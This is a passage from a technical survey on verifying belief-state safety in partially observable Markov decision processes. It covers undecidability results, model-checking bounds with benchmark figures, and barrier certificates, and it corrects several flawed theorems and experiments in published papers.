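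The beliefs that satisfy both inequalities form a triangle that leaves out a small area around certainty of high interest. Its corners are certainty of low interest, certainty of medium interest and the belief $(0.0018,\ 0.0981,\ 0.9001)$. The six updates turn these three corners into eighteen beliefs, all of which satisfy both inequalities. The third corner comes closest to violating them after no advertisements and observation $z_3$, with ratios of 0.00203 and 0.1092. The triangle is therefore invariant under every policy, and it contains the uniform belief. Starting from the uniform belief, no policy can raise the probability of high interest above 0.9001, and the given policy brings it arbitrarily close to 0.8998.

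The two ratios in the inequalities come from the limit of the belief under repeated $z_3$, rounded down slightly to leave a margin. With a few hidden states, such inequalities are easy to guess and check. An optimisation program can search for a barrier certificate, which can describe an invariant region with curved boundaries.

Cutting the simplex at the policy's boundary raises the lower limit here and leaves the upper limit unchanged. If the action is unrestricted, one update can reduce the probability of high interest to 0.020, but only when the broadcaster is certain of low interest and shows no advertisements, which the policy never allows. The policy withholds advertisements only in the triangle with corners $(0,0,1)$, $(0.5,0,0.5)$ and $(0,0.5,0.5)$. After one update from that triangle, the probability is at least 0.118, even with $z_1$. The lowest value after one update under the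 policy is 0.028, reached from the region where it shows advertisements.

### What no algorithm can decide

The viewer's triangle settles one model, but no algorithm can settle every model. The most direct proof concerns *probabilistic automata*, which are POMDPs without informative observations, so that the belief depends only on the actions taken. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) lists three undecidable problems for them:

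- Paz showed that no algorithm can always decide whether some finite sequence of actions reaches a goal state with probability at least $\lambda$.
- Gimbert and Oualhadj showed the same for the question of whether the probability can come arbitrarily close to 1.
- Madani, Hanks and Condon considered automata that are known to fall into one of two cases. Either some sequence succeeds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, or every sequence succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. No algorithm can always tell which case holds, for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and one half.

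Paz's result applies directly to limits on beliefs. If the system never leaves a goal state, the probability of having reached the goal equals the belief in the goal states. When the goal states are the unsafe ones, the result implies that no algorithm can decide, for every model, whether the belief in the unsafe states stays below $\lambda$ at all times under all policies. The third result also rules out approximation, because an algorithm that always estimated the best success probability with an error below one half could separate the two cases for a small enough $\varepsilon$.

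Chatterjee, Chmelík and Tracol (2016) studied POMDPs with ω-regular objectives, which are conditions on infinite runs, such as visiting a certain state infinitely often. It is undecidable in general whether some policy meets such an objective with probability 1, but the problem is decidable in exponential time if the policy may have only finitely many memory states.

The preprint of *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* cites this paper when it calls two of its own problems undecidable: whether the belief satisfies a limit at a chosen time $\tau$, and whether the total reward up to $\tau$ stays below a given amount. With a fixed $\tau$, a known starting belief and rational numbers in the model, both are decidable because the tree of possible beliefs is finite, but the size of the tree makes them difficult. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that exact planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-hard,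 so a fast algorithm for it would also solve every problem solvable with a modest amount of computer memory. Their result holds even if each state always produces the same observation.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) also claims too much when it states that even near-optimal solutions are undecidable when rewards are discounted. If each reward is at most $R$ in size and is discounted by a factor $\gamma < 1$ per step, the rewards after step $N$ add up to at most $\gamma^N R/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, 90 steps therefore give the value to within 1% of the largest possible total. A program could find a near-optimal solution by checking a finite tree, although with six branches per step the tree would have about $10^{70}$ leaves.

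Two results about dynamical systems are often cited alongside these. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1995), Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya studied automata in which each variable changes at a rate between two constants. They proved that reachability is decidable if a variable is reset whenever its permitted rates change, and undecidable without that condition. Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved in 2000 that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of matrices, whether all products of the two stay bounded.

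These theorems rule out general methods for hybrid and switched systems that belief analysis could have borrowed, but neither determines whether belief safety is decidable. Products of the matrices $M_{a,z}$ are always bounded, because each column of each matrix sums to at most one, and so does each column of any product. The undecidability of belief safety follows from the results on probabilistic automata.

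The problem is easier for the POMDPs studied in *Revealing POMDPs* (2025), where every action has at least some minimum probability of revealing the state with certainty. An algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a target belief within $T$ steps in these models. With $n$ states, its running time grows as $T^{n}$, ignoring factors that don't depend on $T$. For three states, that is $T^3$, whereas the number of branches grows exponentially with $T$. The viewer's model is not in this class, because no number of likes reveals the level of interest with certainty.

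### How model checkers unfold the belief space

PRISM and Storm are probabilistic model checkers, which compute probabilities in Markov models with guaranteed precision. For a POMDP, they work with the *belief MDP*, a decision process whose states are beliefs and whose transition probabilities are those of the observations. They usually compute the highest probability, over all policies that act on observations, that the hidden state enters a chosen set. If that set contains the unsafe states, an upper bound on this probability is a safety guarantee for every policy. The probability is an average over all records of observations, whereas the polytope bounds hold for each record separately.

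*Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) uses a nine-state model to show why partial observability matters. A policy that sees the state can reach the chosen set with certainty. Policies that see only the observations can reach it with probability above 0.65, but never as high as 0.70. A check that ignored partial observability would therefore reject an upper limit of 0.70 on this probability, even though every policy that sees only the observations meets it.

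Since the belief MDP is usually infinite, the program explores only part of it and stops at certain beliefs, called cut-offs. At each of them it needs a number that is certain to be at least as large as the true value. Knowing the state can only help a policy that tries to reach the unsafe set, so

$$V(b) \le \sum_q b(q)\, V_{\text{full}}(q),$$

where $V(b)$ is the highest probability of reaching the set from belief $b$, and $V_{\text{full}}(q)$ is the highest probability from state $q$ for a policy that sees the state. Standard methods compute $V_{\text{full}}$ quickly. Suppose a pump has a fault probability of 0.3, and the worst fully informed operator causes an accident with probability 0.2 from a working pump and 0.9 from a faulty one. The bound is then $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.41$. The program replaces everything after this belief with a 41% chance of an accident and a 59%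 chance of safety. The explored part is now a finite model, and solving it gives a sound upper bound for the starting belief.

Cut-offs alone give poor bounds when beliefs converge slowly to a limit, or when full information would make the accident certain. Bork and colleagues therefore combine them with a grid, using a method Lovejoy published in 1991. A grid of resolution 4 contains the beliefs whose entries are multiples of one quarter. The program replaces a belief between grid points with a lottery over neighbouring grid points. For example, a fault probability of 0.3 becomes 0.25 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2, which averages to 0.3. The substitution is sound because $V$ is convex, so its value at the original belief is at most its average value over the lottery. In effect, the lottery gives the policy extra information. For three states that share an observation,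 the grid has 15 points at resolution 4 and 91 at resolution 12.

After solving the finite model, the program explores more beliefs or refines the grid where the approximation is coarse, then solves the model again. It can stop at any time and still give a valid bound.

No policy can exceed the best possible value, so the value of any fixed policy can serve as a lower bound at a cut-off. If a fixed policy causes an accident with probability 0.05 from a working pump and 0.6 from a faulty one, the value at a fault probability of 0.3 is at least $0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.215$. Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022), in *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*, add a technique called *belief clipping*, which removes some probability from a belief so that the rest, after normalising, matches a belief the program already analyses. For example, if a belief gives probability 1/4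 to one state and 3/4 to another, clipping away the 1/4 leaves certainty of the second state. The value of the original belief is then at least 3/4 of the value when the second state is certain, plus 1/4 of the lowest value that any policy could have from the first state.

These bounds are for the policy most likely to reach the set, but a verifier may need to check one fixed policy. The upper bound still applies, since no policy can exceed the maximum. To get a sharper result, the program can follow only the actions that the policy takes. At the cut-offs, it can use the most dangerous fully informed policy for the upper bound and the least dangerous one for the lower bound. Averaging over neighbouring grid points may give too low a value for a fixed policy, because its accident probability can jump where the policy changes its action and so need not be convex.

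### Model sizes and gaps

The 2022 paper compared its lower bounds with upper bounds from the 2020 method. In the Drone benchmarks, a drone must reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle that it sees only at close range. In the Refuel benchmarks, a vehicle with limited energy must reach a target without observing its own position. Reaching the target is desirable in both, but the calculation is the same for an unsafe set. The values for the two network benchmarks are expected rewards, not probabilities. The table lists the lower bounds from cut-offs without clipping and their computation times.

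| Benchmark | States | Observations | Lower bound | Upper bound | Time for lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel 06 | 208 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.69 | under 1 s |
| Refuel 08 | 470 | 66 | 0.45 | 0.51 | under 1 s |
| Drone 4-1 | 1,226 | 384 | 0.79 | 0.94 | under 1 s |
| Drone 4-2 | 1,226 | 761 | 0.86 | 0.97 | under 1 s |
| Network 2-8-20 | about 20,000 | 4,909 | 537 | 558 | 2.3 s |
| Network 3-8-20 | about 200,000 | about 20,000 | 769 | 819 | 290 s |

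Bork and colleagues report that most of their lower bounds are within 10% of the true value. The first Drone model has the widest gap between bounds in the table, and its lower bound could be up to 16% too low. Clipping did not improve the results on the smaller network model, and at its coarsest setting it increased the running time from 2.3 to 98.5 seconds. PRISM's older grid method took 39 minutes to find a value of 557 for the smaller model, which shows that the upper bound was closer than the lower bound. The grid method ran out of time or memory on the larger network model.

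The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. In the 2020 experiments, the Crypt 6 benchmark had about 70,000 states but only about 20,000 reachable beliefs. Storm listed them all and found the exact probability, 0.2, in 8.5 seconds. The grid worked poorly on this model, giving an upper bound of 0.84 even at resolution 12. Refuel 08, with 470 states, was much harder. A policy that sees the state succeeds with probability 0.99, which gives an initial upper bound. A grid of resolution 4 lowered this bound to 0.76, and repeated refinement brought it to 0.58 before the program used up its 32 gigabytes of memory. The lower bound was 0.45. Bork and colleagues found that most of the effort went into storing beliefs and finding their grid neighbours, while solving the resulting finite models took comparatively little.

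A later method, from *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024), chooses more carefully which beliefs to explore. It follows one promising sequence of beliefs at a time to some depth, updating an upper and a lower bound along the way. The lower bound is represented by alpha-vectors, so updating it at one belief also improves it at others. The paper reports that the method expands orders of magnitude fewer beliefs than Storm. The paper also reports tests of planners designed for discounted rewards, which found no reliable way to make them perform well on these problems. Raising the discount factor, which gives distant events more weight, made these planners search deeper, but in models where beliefs run in loops, such as the two Refuel benchmarks, the deeper search could be ineffective or fail to finish.

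Storm's current version returns both bounds in one call. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial by Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), applies it to a children's board game in which the players have to collect all the fruit before a raven arrives. The model has 22,469 states and 546 observations, and the players see only which kinds of fruit are left, not how many pieces. Both bounds on the best winning probability begin with 0.63135, the same value as with full information, because the players can count the fruit they have picked. In a variant, someone steals an unknown amount of fruit before the game starts, so counting no longer reveals the state. The bounds again agree to five digits, at 0.65986, slightly below the 0.66574 that players with full information achieve. The tutorial describes the first game's belief MDP as simple enough for tight bounds, and notes that verifying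 the variant takes significantly longer than verifying its fully observable version.

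## Barrier certificates and Lyapunov-like functions on beliefs

Unfolding the belief space requires storing a growing number of beliefs or polytopes. A barrier certificate replaces them with a single function of the belief. Checking the function means verifying a few inequalities, without simulation, and finding it is an optimisation problem. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* states the conditions for beliefs and builds several further theorems on them. Its basic barrier theorem is correct, but some of the others need corrections that change what the published experiments prove.

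### The barrier conditions

Suppose the belief has to be safe at a chosen time $\tau$. A function $B(t,b)$ of time and belief is a barrier certificate if

1. $B(0,b) < 0$ at every starting belief,
2. $B(\tau,b) > 0$ at every unsafe belief, and
3. $B(t, f_a(b,z)) \le B(t-1,b)$ for every time $t$ from 1 to $\tau$, every belief $b$, every action $a$ and every observation $z$ that has positive probability at $b$ under $a$.

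To see that these conditions suffice, take any run $b_0, b_1, \dots, b_\tau$. Applying the third condition at each step gives

$$B(\tau,b_\tau) \le B(\tau-1,b_{\tau-1}) \le \dots \le B(0,b_0) < 0 .$$

An unsafe $b_\tau$ would have a positive value, so $b_\tau$ is safe.

The third condition must hold for every action, so the proof covers every policy. To verify a single policy, it is enough to check the action that the policy takes at $b$. The condition must also hold for every possible observation, however improbable. Certificates whose conditions only need to hold on average over the observations give probabilistic guarantees, which the next section covers.

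The viewer example has a simple certificate. The corner calculation showed that no update can raise the probability of high interest above 0.9243. To prove that this probability is at most 0.93 at time $\tau \ge 1$, let

$$B(t,b) = -0.003 \ \text{ for } t < \tau, \qquad B(\tau,b) = b(q_3) - 0.93 .$$

The function is negative at the start and positive at every belief with $b(q_3) > 0.93$. It stays constant until the last step, when its new value is at most $0.9243 - 0.93 = -0.0057$, which is below $-0.003$. All three conditions hold for every policy and every starting belief.

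A certificate exists whenever every run ends strictly below the limit. Let $W(t,b)$ be the largest unsafe probability that any actions and observations can produce at time $\tau$, starting from belief $b$ at time $t$. $W$ cannot rise along a run, because each step can only remove possible continuations, so $B = W - \lambda$ satisfies the conditions. But computing $W$ exactly requires exploring the whole tree of reachable beliefs, so the barrier method saves work only when a much simpler function also separates the runs from the unsafe beliefs. Prajna proved a similar converse for continuous-time systems, showing that every safe system has a barrier certificate under some technical conditions.

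### One deadline or every time

A certificate for time $\tau$ says nothing about earlier times. Consider a system with two states that swaps them at every step, with a sensor that gives no information. It starts in $q_1$, and the limit on the probability of $q_2$ is 0.5. For $\tau = 2$, the functions

$$B(0,b) = b(q_2) - 0.5, \qquad B(1,b) = b(q_1) - 0.5, \qquad B(2,b) = b(q_2) - 0.5$$

satisfy all three conditions, because each swap leaves the value unchanged. The belief is indeed safe at time 2. At time 1, however, it assigns probability 1 to $q_2$.

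The theorem holds for any $\tau$, as the proof in the preprint of *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* remarks, but each new $\tau$ needs its own certificate. A proof of safety at all times up to $\tau$ needs the second condition to require $B(t,b) > 0$ at unsafe beliefs for every $t$ from 0 to $\tau$. Proofs of safety for all time usually use a function $B(b)$ that does not depend on time.

The paper's corollary about rewards has the same gap. It is meant to show that the total reward up to $\tau$ stays below $\gamma$, by capping the reward at each step so that the caps add up to at most $\gamma$. This is reasonable but conservative, since a run could exceed one cap and still have an acceptable total. However, the corollary reuses the condition that applies only at time $\tau$, while its proof needs the cap to hold at every step. Requiring positivity at every time fixes this too.

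A function that does not depend on time can prove safety in cases where no finite computation of reachable states can. One of Prajna's examples is a two-dimensional system whose starting set includes points that approach or leave an unstable equilibrium arbitrarily slowly. Computing the reachable states over any finite time does not show whether this system is safe, but a polynomial of degree four proves that it is safe for all time.

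### From inequalities to a sum-of-squares programme

A computer cannot search through all functions, so the usual approach is to fix a degree $d$ and look for a polynomial. The remaining task is to show that certain polynomials are non-negative. This is NP-hard in general, so a stricter test takes its place, which asks whether the polynomial is a sum of squares of other polynomials. For example,

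$$2x^2 - 2xy + y^2 = (x-y)^2 + x^2 .$$

The coefficients of this polynomial form the matrix with rows $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, which has no negative eigenvalues. Prajna explains that a polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when such a matrix exists for it. For polynomials of higher degree, monomials such as $x^2$ or $xy$ replace the variables. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, can search for the matrix and the unknown coefficients of $B$ together. The search can miss a valid certificate because some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares, but any exact solution it finds proves that the certificate is valid.

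The belief update is a ratio, so the third barrier condition is not yet a polynomial inequality. Write $M$ for the matrix $M_{a,z}$ and $N(b) = \mathbf{1}^\top M b$ for the denominator. If $B$ has degree $d$ in the belief, multiplying the condition by $N(b)^d$ clears every fraction:

$$N(b)^d\, B(t-1,b) \;-\; N(b)^d\, B\!\left(t, \frac{Mb}{N(b)}\right) \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The direction of the inequality doesn't change, because $N(b)$ is positive for every observation that can occur. If the observation is impossible at $b$, then $Mb$ and $N(b)$ are both zero and the condition becomes $0 \ge 0$, so the multiplied form handles undefined updates without a separate rule.

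In the viewer example, the last step of the certificate has degree one. For no advertisements followed by $z_3$, the multiplied condition is

$$0.0108\, b(q_1) + 0.0697\, b(q_2) + 0.0008\, b(q_3) \ge 0 .$$

Every belief satisfies the condition because the entries of a belief are never negative. But the expression is not a sum of squares, since it is negative at $(-1,0,0)$. A programme that requires a sum of squares over all real vectors would therefore reject this certificate, even though $(-1,0,0)$ is not a belief.

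The remedy is to include the constraints that define the simplex. It is enough to write the polynomial in the form

$$s_0(b) + \sum_q s_q(b)\, b(q) + r(b)\Bigl(1 - \sum_q b(q)\Bigr),$$

where $s_0$ and every $s_q$ are sums of squares and $r$ is any polynomial. On the simplex, the last term vanishes and the others are non-negative. In the example, the multipliers $s_q$ are the constants 0.0108, 0.0697 and 0.0008.

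The preprint of *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* states this result in its appendix, but its programmes for the third barrier condition don't use it for the simplex. The omission is serious. Suppose $d$ is odd and the inequality has to hold for all real vectors. For vectors close to zero, the terms of lowest degree dominate, and they add up to

$$N(b)^d \left[ B(t-1,0) - B\!\left(t,\frac{Mb}{N(b)}\right) \right].$$

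Replacing $b$ with $-b$ changes the sign of $N(b)^d$ and leaves the bracket unchanged, so the expression can be non-negative for both vectors only if the bracket is zero. If $M$ is invertible, $B(t,\cdot)$ must then have the same value at every belief, so it cannot separate safe beliefs from unsafe ones. All six of the viewer's matrices are invertible, so the printed programme has no solution of odd degree for this model, even though a linear certificate exists. Prajna's algorithm does attach a multiplier to every set in the problem.

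The preprint's programme also has a sign error in the condition for unsafe beliefs. It requires

$$B(\tau,b) + p(b)\Bigl(\sum_{q \in Q_u} b(q) - \lambda\Bigr) - s$$

to be a sum of squares, where $p$ is itself a sum of squares and $s$ is a positive constant. This makes $B$ positive wherever the unsafe probability is at most $\lambda$, that is, at the safe beliefs. Together with the other conditions, a solution would prove that every run breaks the limit at time $\tau$. Changing the first plus sign to a minus corrects the condition. The error probably comes from *Barrier Certificates for Assured Machine Teaching*, which uses the same formula for the opposite requirement. There, failure means that the belief in the target is below $\lambda$, and the plus sign is right.

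### A function cannot fall forever

The barrier conditions are aimed at one unsafe set. A Lyapunov-like function $V$ instead describes a region that contains every reachable belief, which a verifier can then compare with any number of unsafe sets. The journal version of *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* explains the name by noting that $V$ need not satisfy the usual requirements of a Lyapunov function, which is zero at one point and positive everywhere else. Its theorem considers the level set

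$$\mathcal{V} = \{\, b : V(b) \le 1 \,\}$$

and requires that the starting belief lies in $\mathcal{V}$ and that $V(f_a(b,z)) < V(b)$ for every $b$ in $\mathcal{V}$, every action and every observation. The theorem concludes that the belief never leaves $\mathcal{V}$.

No continuous function meets these requirements. The set $\mathcal{V}$ is closed and bounded, so a continuous $V$ reaches its minimum on it at some belief $b^*$. The next belief would also lie in $\mathcal{V}$ and would need a lower value, which is a contradiction. The theorem is true, but only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. Polynomials are continuous, so the paper's proposed search can never succeed. Its sum-of-squares version has the stricter requirement that $V$ fall by a fixed margin. Discontinuous functions don't help in the two-state example with alternating readings, because the belief returns to an earlier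 value after two steps, so $V$ cannot fall at both steps.

The conclusion needs much less than the theorem assumes. It is enough that

$$V(f_a(b,z)) \le 1 \quad \text{whenever} \quad V(b) \le 1 ,$$

and that the starting belief satisfies $V(b_0) \le 1$. By induction, every later belief then stays in the set, although $V$ may go up and down inside it.

Replacing "falls" with "never rises" would also make the theorem usable in principle, and the third barrier condition requires exactly this. But even this is usually too strict for a function that does not depend on time. In the viewer example, repeated $z_3$ without advertisements drives every belief towards a limit where the probability of high interest is 0.90, and repeated $z_1$ drives every belief towards a limit where it is about 0.02. A continuous function that never rises must have the same value at both limits, because a run can go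 from near either limit towards the other. No belief can have a lower value, because every belief can be driven towards these limits. The limits for the other four combinations of action and observation must also have this same lowest value.

Among polynomials of degree at most three, this leaves only constants. On the line through any two of these limits, the polynomial reaches its minimum at two points, which a polynomial of degree at most three in one variable can do only if it is constant. Since the six limits do not all lie on one line, we can choose four that are not all on one line, and these give at least four such lines. Subtracting the minimum gives a polynomial that is zero on all of these lines. A non-zero polynomial of degree at most three can be zero on at most three lines, so the original polynomial must be constant. The certificate at the beginning of this section avoids the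 problem only because it changes with time.

Prajna gives weaker conditions for the jumps of a hybrid system. A belief jumps at every step, so these conditions apply directly to beliefs. One requires $B(f_a(b,z)) \le \kappa\, B(b)$ everywhere, where $\kappa \ge 0$ is a constant fixed in advance, such as 0 or 1. Another requires $B(f_a(b,z)) \le 0$ only where $B(b) \le 0$. With $B = V - 1$, this second condition is the repaired condition. The table compares the conditions for the viewer under every policy, using a time-independent function.

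| Requirement on the next belief | Type of search | Best result for the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| $B(f_a(b,z)) \le B(b)$ at every belief ($\kappa = 1$) | Convex | Only constants, up to degree three |
| $B(f_a(b,z)) \le 0$ at every belief ($\kappa = 0$) | Convex | Linear function, $b(q_3) \le 0.925$ |
| $B(f_a(b,z)) \le 0$ where $B(b) \le 0$ | Not convex | Linear function, $b(q_3) \le 0.902$ |

The choice $\kappa = 0$ ignores the current belief, so it gives the same bound as updating the corners of the simplex, apart from rounding. The last row comes from the function

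$$V(b) = 1 + 0.109\, b(q_3) - b(q_2),$$

whose level set contains the beliefs with $b(q_2) \ge 0.109\, b(q_3)$. This set is a triangle with corners at certainty of low interest, certainty of medium interest and the belief $(0,\ 0.0983,\ 0.9017)$. All eighteen updated corners satisfy the inequality. The closest case is the third corner after no advertisements and $z_3$, where the ratio of medium to high interest becomes 0.1092. The two inequalities used earlier gave a limit of 0.9001, so a single linear function loses very little.

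The stronger result is harder to compute. To express "whenever $V(b) \le 1$" as a sum of squares, the programme subtracts a multiplier times $1 - V(b)$. Both the multiplier and $V$ are unknown, and their product makes the problem non-convex. For the linear function above and the update with no advertisements and $z_3$, the constant multiplier 0.073 works, but 0.072 and 0.074 do not. The problem becomes convex if either the multiplier or $V$ is fixed.

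Prajna alternates between the two searches. In an example with two modes, the first three rounds proved safety for disturbances of size up to 0.005, 0.625 and 1, respectively. The method may stop before it finds the best solution.

### Certificates for each action

A model with many actions places many conditions on one function. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* therefore proposes a separate certificate $B_a$ for each action, so that the searches can run in parallel, and then combines them by taking a weighted average. The theorem requires every $B_a$ to be negative at the start, positive at unsafe beliefs and never rising under any action $a'$:

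$$B_a(t, f_{a'}(b,z)) \le B_a(t-1,b) \quad \text{for every pair } (a,a').$$

But then each $B_a$ already satisfies all the conditions of the basic theorem, so one of them is enough and averaging is unnecessary. The searches are no smaller either, since each still includes every action, and running them in parallel solves the same problem once per action.

The corresponding theorem for Lyapunov-like functions has the same structure, but a second function can be useful once the condition has been repaired. Each function gives a set that the belief never leaves, so the belief also stays in the intersection of these sets, as with the viewer's two inequalities. The searches for these functions need different objectives or multipliers, because otherwise they may all return the same function.

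*Barrier Certificates for Assured Machine Teaching*, the earlier paper, has the opposite problem. It tests each certificate only under its own action, which makes the searches smaller but the theorem false. Suppose a system has three states and a sensor that gives no information. Action $a$ swaps $q_1$ and $q_2$, and action $a'$ swaps $q_2$ and $q_3$. The system starts in $q_1$, and the probability of $q_3$ must not exceed 0.5. Consider

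$$B_a(b) = b(q_3) - 0.5, \qquad B_{a'}(b) = 0.5 - b(q_1).$$

Both functions are negative at the start and positive at unsafe beliefs, and each stays constant under its own action. Repeating either action alone is therefore safe, but taking $a$ and then $a'$ is not, because it moves the system from $q_1$ to $q_3$ with certainty.

Several certificates can share the work if the conditions link them. Let $B_a$ apply to beliefs whose most recent action was $a$, and require

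$$B_{a'}(t, f_{a'}(b,z)) \le B_a(t-1,b) \quad \text{for every pair } (a,a').$$

If every function is negative at the start and positive at unsafe beliefs, the original proof still works, with the function changing whenever the action does. The minimum of the functions at each belief then gives a single certificate that covers every policy. This minimum can have kinks, so a family of polynomials can describe a barrier that one polynomial of the same degree could not.

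### Certificates for each region of a policy

When the policy is known, the natural division is by region. The region theorem in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* assigns a function $B_i$ to each region $i$, where the policy takes action $a_i$. It requires $B_i$ to be positive at unsafe beliefs in its region, negative at the starting belief, and never rising when the policy acts from within the region:

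$$B_i(t, f_{a_i}(b,z)) \le B_i(t-1,b) \quad \text{for every } b \text{ in region } i.$$

If the next belief lies in another region $j$, $B_j$ applies instead of $B_i$, and no condition relates the two functions. A run can therefore have a low value of $B_i$ just before it crosses into region $j$ and a high value of $B_j$ immediately after.

The pump shows that the theorem is false as stated. Its policy runs the pump while the fault probability $b$ is below 0.5 and repairs it otherwise. Take a limit of 0.85, a deadline of $\tau = 11$ hours, a pump that starts in working order, and the functions

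$$B_1(b) = -1 \ \text{ below } 0.5, \qquad B_2(b) = b - 0.85 \ \text{ from } 0.5 \text{ upwards}.$$

The first region contains no unsafe beliefs, and $B_2$ is positive at all unsafe beliefs in the second. Both functions are negative at $b = 0$. The first function is constant, and the second falls at every repair, because even after an alarm the repair leaves $b$ below 0.48. All the published conditions hold, so the theorem implies that $b$ cannot exceed 0.85 at hour 11. But the sequence of eleven readings described earlier gives a fault probability of 0.89 at that hour. The jump occurs when the belief crosses from the first region to the second, and none of the conditions covers that crossing.

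Prajna had already given the missing condition for hybrid systems in 2005. For beliefs, it becomes

$$B_j(t, f_{a_i}(b,z)) \le B_i(t-1,b) \quad \text{whenever } b \text{ is in region } i \text{ and } f_{a_i}(b,z) \text{ is in region } j.$$

This includes the case $j = i$. The proof then follows the run from region to region, using the function for the current region. If the policy allows either action on a boundary, the check must cover both actions. As before, functions that do not depend on time need only satisfy a weaker condition, that $B_j$ is at most 0 at the next belief whenever $B_i(b) \le 0$.

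This version rules out the pump's false proof for the limit of 0.85. When $b$ is just below 0.5, an alarm raises the fault probability to almost 0.899, where $B_2$ is about 0.05, so the crossing condition fails. With $b - 0.9$ in place of $B_2$, the condition holds, and the two functions restate the earlier invariance proof for the limit of 0.9 as a certificate.

The theorem's initial condition is also too strong. It requires every $B_i$ to be negative at the starting belief, even though that belief normally lies in only one region and the other functions are not defined there. Prajna's condition applies only to the function for the region where the run begins. The sum-of-squares programme in the preprint of *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* avoids this problem, but not the one with crossings. The programme includes a multiplier for the region, and if the starting belief lies outside the region,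 a large enough multiplier satisfies the condition whatever the value of $B_i$.

The paper's proof combines the regional functions into a weighted average, which is undefined at any belief where only one of them is defined. The theorem on regional Lyapunov-like functions has the same two gaps, and it also requires the functions to always decrease, which is impossible. The 2020 journal version states all these theorems with the same conditions as the 2019 preprint.

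### The advertising experiment

The preprint of *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* reports that functions of degree three show that a belief that starts uniform cannot reach certainty of high interest, while functions of degree one do not. The corner bound confirms that this certainty is unreachable, but the programme the preprint describes cannot produce that result.

The programme searches for a function $V$ and a level $\gamma$, with the starting belief in the set where $V \le \gamma$. It drops the fixed margin by which $V$ had to fall, so solutions are no longer impossible. To keep the problem convex, it also fixes the multiplier in advance as

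$$p(b) = b(q_1)^d + b(q_2)^d ,$$

where $d$ is the degree. Inside the level set, $V$ must therefore fall at each step by an amount proportional to $p(b)\,(\gamma - V(b))$, with a positive factor. At the belief where $V$ is lowest, it cannot fall at all, so this product has to be zero there. Unless $V$ equals $\gamma$ throughout the set, $p$ must be zero, and the only belief at which that happens is certainty of high interest. The level set then contains exactly the belief that the experiment was meant to exclude.

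The remaining possibility is that $V$ equals $\gamma$ throughout the level set. Then $V$ would have its minimum at the uniform belief and at the three beliefs that can follow it when the broadcaster shows advertisements. These four beliefs are not all on one line, so by the argument about lines, $V$ must be constant if it is a polynomial of degree three or less. The level set is then the whole simplex, which also contains the belief that interest is certainly high.

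The preprint's figure for degree three shows a set without that belief. The code may have differed from the printed programme, or the solver may have returned a function that does not exactly satisfy the conditions. Either way, the experiment is not evidence that the problem needs a high-degree function. With the repaired condition, the linear function $V(b) = 1 + 0.109\,b(q_3) - b(q_2)$ excludes certainty of high interest for every policy, including the broadcaster's. The failure at degree one came from the condition and the fixed multiplier.

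### The machine-teaching experiment

In the second, larger experiment, a teacher guides a learner across a four-by-four grid. Each of the 16 squares is a hypothesis, and the learner's current square is the hidden state. At each trial, the teacher chooses one of 16 examples, which marks a square as explored. The learner prefers nearby squares and moves further away only when the neighbouring squares have been explored. The teacher observes whether the learner labels the example correctly. Safety here means that the belief in the target square is at least $\lambda$ by a given trial, so beliefs below this threshold are unsafe.

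The experiment compares two existing teaching algorithms. Myopic looks one step ahead and chooses the example that gives the target the best worst-case rank among the learner's remaining hypotheses. Ada-L leads the learner through intermediate hypotheses that get closer to the target. For each algorithm, the preprint of *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* starts with a deadline of 16 trials and shortens it until the programme no longer finds a certificate. All polynomials have degree two, and the learner always starts at square $(1,1)$.

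| Target | Algorithm | Required belief in target | Trials reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,3)$ | Myopic | 0.6 | 9 |
| $(3,3)$ | Myopic | 0.8 | 11 |
| $(3,3)$ | Ada-L | 0.8 | 6 |
| $(3,3)$ | Ada-L | 0.9 | 7 |
| $(3,4)$ | Myopic | 0.55 | 15 |
| $(3,4)$ | Myopic | 0.8 | No certificate found |
| $(3,4)$ | Ada-L | 0.8 | 9 |
| $(3,4)$ | Ada-L | 0.9 | 10 |

*Barrier Certificates for Assured Machine Teaching* had already reported the same figures for the target $(3,4)$.

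The difference between the algorithms agrees with the preprint's example teaching sequences, in which Ada-L reaches the target sooner. But the numbers of trials are not proven, because the programme uses the region theorem without the crossing condition. A teaching policy has to change examples as the belief moves, so crossings between regions are normal. The pump's false certificate shows that the remaining conditions can hold when the conclusion is wrong. Some or all of the figures may still be correct, and rerunning the programme with the crossing condition would show which have a valid certificate.

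The preprint also overstates the comparison when it says the method shows that Myopic performs poorly and that Ada-L is guaranteed to converge. Failing to find a certificate does not show that an algorithm is slow. The search allowed only polynomials of degree two, and to save time it replaced the sum-of-squares test with a stricter one that accepts only diagonally dominant matrices. Either restriction could have excluded a valid certificate for Myopic. Even valid certificates for Ada-L would cover only one starting square, two targets and particular deadlines.

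The learner is described as avoiding explored squares, so its next move depends on all the squares marked so far, but the model's transition probabilities depend only on the current square and the latest example. A faithful model would also have to record the marked squares. The teacher knows which examples it has shown, so recording them adds no uncertainty, but the belief over 16 squares would no longer be enough to predict what follows.

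A program can check an experiment of this size directly. The policy fixes the example at each trial, and the learner's answer has two possible values, so 16 trials produce at most $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ records. The program can compute the belief in the target after each record, with the marked squares included, and find the earliest trial at which the threshold holds in every case.

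## From every observation sequence to guarantees in probability

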